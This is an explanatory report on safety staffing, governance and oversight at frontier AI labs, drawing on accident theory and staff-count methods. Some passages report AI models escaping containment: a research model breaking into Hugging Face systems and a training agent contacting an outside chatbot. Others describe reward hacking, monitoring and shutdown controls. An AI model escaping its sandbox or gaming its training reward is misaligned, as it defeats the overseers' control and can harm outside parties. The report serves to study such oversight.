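# Safety staffing and institutional governance at frontier AI laboratories

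## Who does safety work at an AI lab and who oversees it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two best known. Google DeepMind and Meta do the same work inside much larger businesses, and xAI is one of the companies that Elon Musk controls. Each lab employs safety staff, whose main job is to find, reduce or oversee harm from the company's models. Each also has institutional governance, which consists of the boards, committees, reporting lines, rules and reviews that determine who may approve, delay or stop work on a model. Critics usually complain about both together, saying that too few people do safety work and that those who do it can't stop anything, but a company could fix either problem without fixing the other.

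Many of the rules are in a company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies, including all five labs named above, had published one by December 2025. Publishing was voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

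### The kinds of safety staff

Job titles differ between labs. Alignment researchers work on getting a model to do what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of this work happens during reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or person scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A model can learn to score well without doing the task, so alignment researchers look for cheating and test whether good behaviour holds up in unfamiliar settings. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a network computes while producing an answer and try to work out what they represent. Some of this research is turned into everyday tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring samples this internal activity at every token (a word or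 piece of a word), is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing required.

Dangerous-capability evaluators measure how much harm a model could do, whether at someone's request or on its own. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, they run automated tests on every model the policy covers. Where they need more evidence, they add slower "deep dives", such as expert attempts to break the model or biology laboratory studies. For biological weapons, they test the model on five steps, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and check whether it could order precursor materials online. The results help determine whether a model counts as High, meaning it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, or Critical, meaning it opens an unprecedented one. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models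 also need them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to revise the policy before it had one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, two weeks after the company announced a rewrite of the policy.

Safeguards and abuse-prevention staff deal mostly with the people who use the model. They build classifiers, which are smaller programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions, and they investigate and ban accounts. The older task of security staff is to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. They now also have to keep models from escaping, using sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), restricted network access and staff on call around the clock.

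Policy, legal and compliance staff write the rules and report incidents to regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document meant to satisfy Californian and European Union law, puts the legal department in charge of the process for changing the rules and allows the heads of safety systems, preparedness and information security, among others, to propose changes. This work is separate from technical safety work, which covers alignment training, evaluation, monitoring, containment and safeguards. A count of safety staff can therefore vary considerably depending on whether it includes policy staff or the whole security department.

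### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before each move to a new stage, according to a Japanese news summary of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think it can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Training takes place without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and OpenAI sets teams of its own strongest models to look for flaws in them. Monitoring covers everything the model produces, including its chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before its answer. OpenAI also checks how easy each model is to monitor, because a model that writes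 down its intention to cheat is easier to catch. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was still working towards a full safety case of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power.

Then OpenAI employees start using the model for real work. The model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI treats this step as a large change in risk, though it gets less public attention than a product launch. Staff first test the model for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction, and replay past sessions of Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. The internal model has the same classifiers against cyberattacks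 and biological weapons as the public version.

Before public release, the lab runs more evaluations, publishes the results in a report called a system card and has outsiders test the most capable models. After release, investigators search across accounts for attackers, people copying the model and misbehaviour by the model itself.

Stopping a model requires technical controls as well as authority. OpenAI runs its research jobs through a central control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the job didn't build in an off switch. Human responses can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞, stopping the job took two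 and a half hours.

### Who can say no

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision on a release. The main internal reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group receives one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, and can then recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. Its conclusions are only recommendations, and the rules explicitly allow leadership to decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

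The group is hard to count as an independent safety function, meaning staff who check the work of others and do not report to the people whose work they check, because its members owe their seats to the executives who decide on the release. The arrangement has some advantages, since reviewers who work close to the teams probably learn more, and a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible. The group settles some questions itself, such as whether an ambiguous case falls under the policy and, under the newer disclosure rules, whether to publish an incident when staff disagree. OpenAI has also begun to bring in outside reviewers. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

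The board oversees the chief executive, Sam Altman, and has a Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that when he left, the committee gained the authority to delay launches, where before it could only make recommendations. A year later Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, that could halt a release it found unsafe. The April 2025 rules give the committee narrower powers: it can review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board. Under the May 2026 document, material changes to that framework go to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than approval.

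The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to the Foundation, the committee oversees safety and security practices at both organizations and has a new member, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, so the nonprofit and the company are less separate than their legal forms suggest. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders cannot tell from the withheld release alone whether the chief executive, the advisory group or the committee made the decision.

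Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its shares went on sale to the public, describes how the company divides voting power among classes of stock. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds Class T stock. This stock lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, but it carries no other general vote and no claim on profits. Through a company of their own, the seven co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on all matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees get Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters. Ordinary investors have one vote per Class A share, and Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, carry no votes.

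On paper, the trustees choose most of the people who oversee the chief executive, and the founders win any other vote in which they agree among themselves. Two founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are chief executive and president, and Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and as giving the Trust control of the company only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, although the filing lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise. The trustees have only indirect power over any particular model, because they can change the directors but the share terms give them no vote on a release.

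Google DeepMind answers to its parent company, Alphabet, and relies on internal councils, which in 2025 included an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes that elect Meta's board. METR's comparison of published frameworks is the best common basis for assessing these two companies and xAI, but it is a year old, and companies revise their frameworks often.

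| Company | Who stands above the lab's chief executive | Framework sets conditions for halting release (December 2025) | Framework sets conditions for halting development (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, under the control of the OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | A board whose majority the Trust elects | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board | Yes | Yes |
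| Meta | A board that the chief executive can outvote as a shareholder | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Elon Musk, as controlling owner | Yes | No |

How well a condition for halting development works depends on who decides whether a model has met it. Meta, for instance, committed to stop development if a model reached the company's critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the danger. Meta's own staff would make that judgement. xAI used looser wording, describing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

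### What would count as evidence

Arguments about weak safety at the labs often conflate three claims: that safety staffing is low or falling, that organisational weakness comes before technical failures, and that organisational weakness causes those failures. Each claim needs different evidence, and headcounts are far from enough to show causation.

Checking a claim about safety staffing requires counting the people in a stated list of roles on at least two dates. Calling staffing "low" also requires a standard for comparison. The number of safety staff and their share of the workforce can move in opposite directions. If a lab grew from 1,000 to 3,000 employees while its safety staff grew from 100 to 150, the safety share would fall from 10% to 5%. A count also doesn't show changes in authority. If a company moves its evaluators under a product manager, the total stays the same but the evaluators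 lose their independence.

Showing that an institutional weakness came before a safety failure requires dating both, which can be difficult. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI research model bypassed the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, that same month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper is right, the team closed in the second half of July, too late for its closure to have contributed to the break-in at the start of the month.

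Dates alone would not support a causal claim, which also needs a mechanism that someone can trace from the organisation to the error. The same incident supplies part of one. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The April 2025 rules required safety review mainly for deployment, and for models still in development only where the company itself forecast severe risk. Under such rules, one low estimate can lead a company to skip both monitoring and review. This looks like a governance failure, a case in which a rule or body was absent, bypassed, misinformed or ineffective. It does not yet look like a staffing failure, which would need evidence that, for example, evaluators had asked for more time on this model and not received it, or that somebody had warned about it and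 nobody with authority had listened. A larger team might have made the same bad forecast, and might also have been unwilling to give up a fifth of its computing power to monitor a model it thought harmless.

The missing monitor made the model's break-out harder to catch but did not cause it. It was a contributing condition, which is a circumstance that makes a failure more likely or harder to catch but is not enough to produce it. Most plausible claims about staffing describe contributing conditions. The test for such a claim is whether more people, or the same people with more power, would probably have prevented the failure or shortened it.

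A link between safety staffing and failures could have other explanations. Models are becoming more capable while the companies grow, so failures could increase as the share of staff working on safety shrinks, without either causing the other. Commercial pressure could both shrink safety teams and rush testing. Labs that look harder for failures also find more of them. OpenAI says it searches for misbehaviour by its models and lets any employee put an incident forward for publication, so its record may look worse than that of a company that does neither. Incidents can also lead labs to spend more on safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after the July escape. Anyone who simply compared safety spending with incidents across labs might therefore wrongly conclude that safety staff cause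 accidents.

The usual way to test whether weak oversight causes safety failures is to compare cases. Useful comparisons include labs with weak oversight and no known failure, labs with strong oversight that still failed, and the same lab before and after a change in its rules. Because there are only five companies, with different models and disclosure practices, statistics can't rule out many explanations. A causal argument has to rely largely on tracing individual incidents closely enough to establish who knew about the problem and who had the power to act on it.

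## Theories of how organisations cause technical failures

Anyone tracing an AI incident back to the company behind it needs some idea of what kinds of organisational cause to look for. Most of these ideas come from researchers who studied nuclear plants, ships and spacecraft. They disagreed about whether adding people and safeguards makes a dangerous technology safer, a question that matters a great deal to AI labs.

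### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the most pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified hazardous systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part spreads rapidly to others, which leaves little time to step in. Where a system has both properties, small faults combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, however hard its operators try to prevent them.

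On this view, extra safeguards may not make a system safer, because each one adds parts and interactions. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed there as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also thought that backups encourage people to take risks, and he advised against building the most dangerous systems at all. Applied to staffing, the theory implies that a larger safety department may achieve little, or even do harm, if it adds handovers and monitoring tools to a system that people already struggle to understand.

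A group of researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan instead studied organisations that seemed prone to disasters but weren't having them, which they called high-reliability organisations. For the original study, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) spent long periods aboard American aircraft carriers. Almost the whole crew of a carrier changed every forty months, and many of the sailors were about twenty years old. The ships coped by training continually and relying on chief petty officers who had spent years in one specialty. Units normally worked below capacity so that they could take over from one another. Even the lowest-ranking sailors on the flight deck had a duty to stop operations if they saw a danger, and nobody punished them if they turned out to be wrong.

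Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later condensed such findings into five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, close attention to daily operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to whoever knows most about the problem. These habits take people and time. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparation, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to crew and equipment. Their work therefore supports the case for spare capacity, but it also suggests that an organisation can survive high turnover if it keeps its most experienced specialists and continually trains newcomers.

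Dulac and colleagues think the two schools were arguing about different kinds of system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather with little disruption, so safety rarely has to compete with other goals. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work. That is hard to say of a company training a new AI model. OpenAI, for example, underestimated the model that escaped in July 2026. *Organizing for Reliability* also cautions that the original studies covered subunits that may not represent the whole organisation.

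The objection limits what labs can copy from an aircraft carrier, but some practices should still transfer. A sailor on the flight deck has authority only to stop operations, which is a simple action. A lab could give any employee the same power to stop a training run without letting individuals approve risky work on their own. Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's conclusion that nothing can be done, because engineers can often make a system simpler or less tightly coupled. Labs can loosen the coupling by training models without an internet connection and by pausing for review between stages.

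*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) was an early application of the high-reliability school's ideas to AI. It argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system together must function as a high-reliability organisation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies the same principles to research practice, proposing public audits, community critique and exercises in which testers try to break a system. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) tries to reconcile the two schools. It argues that good practices prevent accidents for as long as people maintain them, and that a normal accident becomes possible once those practices have decayed.

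### How safe practices wear away

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such decay should be expected even among competent people. He pictured work as movement within a space with three edges, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push everyone away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers move away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures push towards the third edge, so everyday experiments with faster methods tend to drift towards unsafe work.

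Rasmussen's main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, its cargo, its passengers, the harbour and the timetable had each made decisions that looked sensible from their own position, but nobody could see how those decisions combined. Rasmussen concluded that if the particular error that capsized the ship had not occurred, another would probably have caused the accident later.

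Layers of protection can hide an organisation's drift towards unsafe practice. When people skip one check, the others still prevent an accident, so people learn that skipping it is harmless. An additional safety reviewer who faces the same deadline as everyone else is one more layer that can lapse unnoticed. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns worked only while they kept countering the pressure for efficiency. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation was and let them practise working near it. Labs have particular trouble doing this because they often find that boundary only by testing a model they have already trained.

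In her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process that she called the normalisation of deviance. A team sees something that its design did not predict, analyses it, judges the risk acceptable and carries on. When no disaster follows, the team comes to consider the anomaly normal and judges the next, slightly worse one against that new standard. Rasmussen's workers drift because of pressure on time and money, but Vaughan's engineers could go wrong while following the rules and believing their own analysis. Hiring more engineers into the same team would do little to prevent this, because newcomers learn what counts as normal from their colleagues. An outsider who has not grown used to the anomalies is more likely to notice that the standard has changed.

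The delay between a cut in safety effort and its consequences makes both processes worse. In Dulac and colleagues' model of the shuttle programme, pressure to launch reduces the effort put into safety. Accidents usually don't follow for some time, so managers become confident that the cut did no harm and cut again. Safety work also delays launches, which gives managers another reason to lower its priority. For an AI lab, this means that a year without accidents after a safety team shrinks is weak evidence that the team was unnecessary. The delay before an accident also makes the theory hard to test, because a supporter can always reply that the accident hasn't happened yet.

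### Weak layers and missing feedback

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident requires the holes in many slices to line up. Some holes come from active failures, such as an operator switching off an alarm. Others come from latent conditions, which managers and designers create and which may lie dormant for years. Reason listed understaffing, time pressure, fatigue and inexperience among the conditions that provoke errors. He treated understaffing as a contributor to accidents and did not claim that it causes them alone.

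The Swiss cheese model can mislead readers who take it to mean that the holes line up by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a 2005 critique, describes the metaphor that way. Rasmussen held that one competitive pressure can weaken several defences at once, so major accidents are not coincidences of independent failures. If he is right, counting an AI lab's defences overstates how well they protect it.

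Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-wrote the critique of Perrow, treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, regulators and automatic controllers each set limits on what the level below them may do. They need feedback about what is happening, and they act on a mental or programmed model of it. An accident occurs when a limit is missing or unenforced, or when the model no longer matches reality, even if every part works as its designers intended. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software treated false signals from the landing legs as proof of touchdown and shut down the engines, as its specification required.

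Dulac and colleagues give an organisational example: the contaminated water supply of Walkerton, a Canadian town where 2,400 people fell ill and seven died. Ontario's government had closed its water-testing laboratory. The private companies that took over had no duty to report contamination to the ministries, so the people in charge of oversight no longer received the information they needed. On Leveson's account, losing staff is most dangerous when it removes a source of feedback like this. Hiring more evaluators doesn't help if their results don't reach somebody who can stop the work.

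Several groups have applied Leveson's methods to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) identifies one path to harm in which an analyst doesn't have enough time to review a dataset and give the product manager safety requirements before launch, which leads to a badly designed safety filter. This finding comes from a hazard analysis, which works out how things could go wrong, so it shows that short staffing could plausibly cause a technical failure but not how often it does. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's wider advice on management, including the need for a safety information system. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued more broadly in 2026 that an AI model is a component and that safety is a property of the whole system around it.

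Past accidents make it hard to choose between these theories, because the same accident can support several of them. Chernobyl, for example, can be used to support nearly all of them. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* notes that tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Reason emphasised operators who switched safety systems off and a country where people did not report mistakes, while Rasmussen attributed the disaster to drift under cost pressure. Whether Chernobyl was a normal accident is also disputed. Rochlin and colleagues said that it met Perrow's criteria, but according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow later distinguished it from normal accidents as a serious management failure that the technology had not made inevitable.

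It is easy to fit a theory to an AI incident after the fact, so evidence that favours one explanation over the others is more informative. Evidence that a monitoring tool or extra safeguard set off the failure would support Perrow's theory. Records of tests getting shorter with each release would support Rasmussen's. Repeated written decisions to accept the same odd behaviour would support Vaughan's, and a warning that never reached the person with authority would support Leveson's.

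### What a second reviewer adds

The disagreement about safeguards matters for staffing because a second reviewer adds less protection when some of both reviewers' mistakes have the same cause. If two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a model and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a gap in a test suite they both use. Both then miss the same 2% of faults for that reason. Their remaining misses, 8% each, are independent and coincide about 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time. In total, both reviewers miss the same fault about 2.6% of the time, more than two and a half times the rate for independent reviewers.

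Extending the sum to more reviewers, and assuming that the shared cause affects all of them, gives these figures:

| Reviewers, each missing 10% of faults | Faults that all miss, per 1,000: no shared cause | A tenth of misses shared | A fifth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 20 |

If reviewers share a fifth of their misses, hiring more of them cannot bring the number that they all miss below 20. Two reviewers who share only a tenth of their misses bring it to 18. In this example, halving the share of misses that two reviewers have in common therefore helps more than hiring any number of reviewers with the original overlap.

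Headcount still matters, because going from one reviewer to two removes most of the missed faults even in the worst column. Staffing also affects how carefully each person works. If overwork doubled both reviewers' miss rates to 20%, with a fifth of misses still shared, about 66 faults in 1,000 would get past them instead of 26. These percentages are invented, and nobody can work out a lab's real ones from its organisation chart, but the calculation shows which quantities a lab would have to estimate before claiming that a second review makes it much safer.

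Aviation has examples of both kinds of checking. Dulac and colleagues report that a Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because both mechanics had left the O-rings off the newly installed oil plugs. The same maintenance error affected every engine, so having three gave little protection. The aircraft carriers in Rochlin and colleagues' study avoided this problem by design. Four separate engines controlled the cables that caught a landing aircraft, and separate teams set them by hand in different compartments while people elsewhere listened for mistakes. By April 1987, crews on the *Enterprise* had made about a million such settings with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft.

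Adding checkers can also change how everyone else behaves. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in 2004 that hiring more guards at nuclear plants could reduce security. Guards might fail together for a common reason, each might make less effort because others were watching, and managers might take greater risks because they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three ideas, including common-cause failure. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and don't establish that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same reply applies to anyone who cites Perrow or Sagan as a reason not to hire safety staff.

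### The case for an independent safety function

Independence removes some of the shared causes in the calculation above. A reviewer whose promotion depends on the launch date faces the same pressure as the person whose work they review, and a reviewer from the same team has probably learned to accept the same anomalies. Separate staff with their own budget and route to the board are less exposed to both problems. They may still share the builders' assumptions, especially if they rely on the builders' tests, so a separate reporting line is not enough to make a check independent.

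Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has developed this case most fully for AI companies. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied a risk management model that banks and other large companies use. In an AI lab, the first line would be the researchers and product teams who create the risk and manage it day to day. The second would be risk and compliance specialists who support and challenge them. The third would be internal auditors, who would check whether the other two were working and report to the board rather than to the executives in charge of the product. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that labs needed the third line because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and because the companies did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk.

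Schuett also acknowledged that auditors slow work down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practices. Separation can also keep information from a safety team. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) reports an interview in which a systems engineer complained that other engineers held back details from a safety team because they did not consider the systems engineers "technical enough". This is a single account, but the problem is easy to imagine at an AI lab, where even a formally independent safety team can depend completely on a new model's builders for information because they know far more about it than anyone else.

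Rasmussen went further and argued that modern regulation was making the separate safety department obsolete. When the law sets a general goal and leaves the method to the company, safety decisions move to the people who know the work, and ordinary managers weigh safety among other concerns. This is in tension with his own theory, in which cost pressure pushes those same managers towards the limits of safe operation. The two positions are easier to reconcile if builders remain responsible for the safety of their work and someone outside their chain of command checks it. Schuett's first and third lines of defence divide the job roughly this way.

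None of these arrangements works well if employees are afraid to speak or managers don't want to listen. David Manheim, a policy researcher, argues in *Safety culture for AI is important* that most safety measures become box-ticking when people don't care about safety, and gives the example of carmakers that cheated on emissions tests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends that AI developers build a culture in which leaders are committed to safety and employees can discuss risks without fear of retaliation. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating culture as a component that a company can install. It argues that culture makes it legitimate for a junior person to overrule a senior one, but that someone still has to make the decision to overrule.

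It is also easy for companies to claim a safety culture, so some researchers want them to produce evidence of it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that regulators could require AI developers to pass independent assessments like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which examine nuclear operators' training, reporting systems and allocation of resources to safety. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) that AI researchers have proposed, because most concentrate on testing a finished model and neglect the decisions that went into making it. One influential proposal implied that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that they matter more for powerful models that nobody fully understands, because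 such models have more need of a safe organisation around them.

Internal auditors could examine some of what those safety cases leave out. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), outside checks on the labs still focused mainly on narrow technical questions and largely missed the risks from companies' own use of their models before release. Internal auditors could monitor a model during that period if executives gave them access to it and the board read their reports.

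## Counting safety staff

Most counts of safety staff at the frontier labs come from outsiders using public information, and the results differ widely. Published figures for OpenAI range from 15 people to about 200. The figures differ partly because people disagree about who counts as safety staff, and partly because those staff are hard to find from outside the company.

### The main counts

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working on safety at the leading AI labs might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the underlying numbers a rough estimate. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a curated news site, puts Parmy Olson's tally at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. According to the summary, the column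 did not define a safety role or disclose its counting method.

The same summary contrasts roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI with two or three at xAI. People often repeat these numbers alongside the 373, but Mentat does not attribute them to Olson or name another source. If they come from Olson's tally, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 safety staff between them; otherwise, the 373 cannot be broken down by lab.

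Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) covers the whole field rather than a few companies. It estimates that 67 active organisations had 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on technical AI safety in September 2025, with two half-time workers counting as one FTE. It puts about 500 more in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The table compares its entries for the five labs with the looser figures in circulation.

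| Company | Technical safety FTEs, September 2025 | Governance FTEs, September 2025 | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | About 200, origin unclear |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | More than 40, from a reader's comment |
| Anthropic | 40 | No entry | None |
| Meta | 5 | No entry | None |
| xAI | No entry | No entry | Two or three, origin unclear |

For the four labs in Olson's column, McAleese's technical entries total 85, less than a quarter of Olson's 373. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain the difference.

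Several readers told McAleese that the lab figures looked too low. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had already passed 40 people, and another was surprised by how small the entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were. McAleese replied that the count covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that it could miss many employees who do such work some of the time. A third reader noted that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between the 2022 and 2025 versions, and inferred that the current figure might be 50–100% too low. That would put the technical field at roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs. This correction is probably too large, because McAleese had also changed how the model filled in past years, and that change alone raised the older numbers.

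Wider definitions give much larger totals. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that several thousand people work on major AI risks if the count includes researchers at the big labs and universities.

A newer survey may narrow the range. In the spring of 2026 MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, hired a contractor to help find every organisation in the field and estimate each one's headcount and spending. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) say that MATS planned to publish the results later that year. MATS also gave McAleese data for the 2025 estimate, so agreement between the two counts would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

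A few of the notes describe how hard it is to count safety staff. One funder held senior positions at four organisations. Contractors, including the one doing the count, were not on any organisation's staff list. A fellowship programme spent perhaps 10–25% of its effort on AI risk, so it was unclear how many of its employees to count. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion and employed an estimated 50 people, but its entire public output seemed to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for applicants. A count based on the company's name would include all 50. The contractor wrote that xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek "basically don't have safety teams".

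### Counting methods and their errors

One method uses public profiles and job titles. An analyst lists everyone on a site such as LinkedIn who gives the lab as their current employer and searches their titles for words like "alignment", "safety" or "red team" (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). The analyst then reads the unclear profiles individually, removes duplicates and divides the count by the lab's total staff. This method misses employees who have no profile or an uninformative title, and many researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff". It also counts people who left without updating their profile, and may count staff who work on physical safety, such as fire safety at a data centre.

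These errors can cancel out, making an inaccurate count look accurate. Suppose a lab of 2,000 people has 100 safety staff. A job title search finds 60 of them and wrongly adds 2% of the other 1,900 employees, or 38 people, for a total of 98. The total is almost right, but nearly two in five of the people counted do other work. If the lab then hires 1,000 salespeople and no safety staff, the same search wrongly adds about 20 of the new hires, and the count of safety staff rises by about a fifth.

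McAleese relied more on team pages, but also looked at LinkedIn, each organisation's publications and the people connected with it before making what McAleese calls an intuitive guess. This probably works well for a nonprofit whose team page shows all twelve employees. For Google DeepMind, McAleese partly estimated how many people the lab's published research agenda would require, which leaves out any research the company has not made public. Clerical errors also matter when the entries are this small. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other.

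Paper authorship gives a count that other people can repeat. The counter defines a safety paper, collects all those that a lab published in some period, lists the authors who worked at the lab and removes duplicates. The result depends heavily on the definition. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) covered research on making AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. It found 80 such papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. A definition that included privacy or biased outputs would have added more papers and authors.

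Delaney mapped research topics and did not try to count staff. A headcount based on paper authorship gives an engineer who helped with one experiment the same weight as a full-time alignment researcher, and it includes authors who have since resigned. Safeguards engineers and abuse investigators may never publish, so a company could double its staff in those roles without changing the count.

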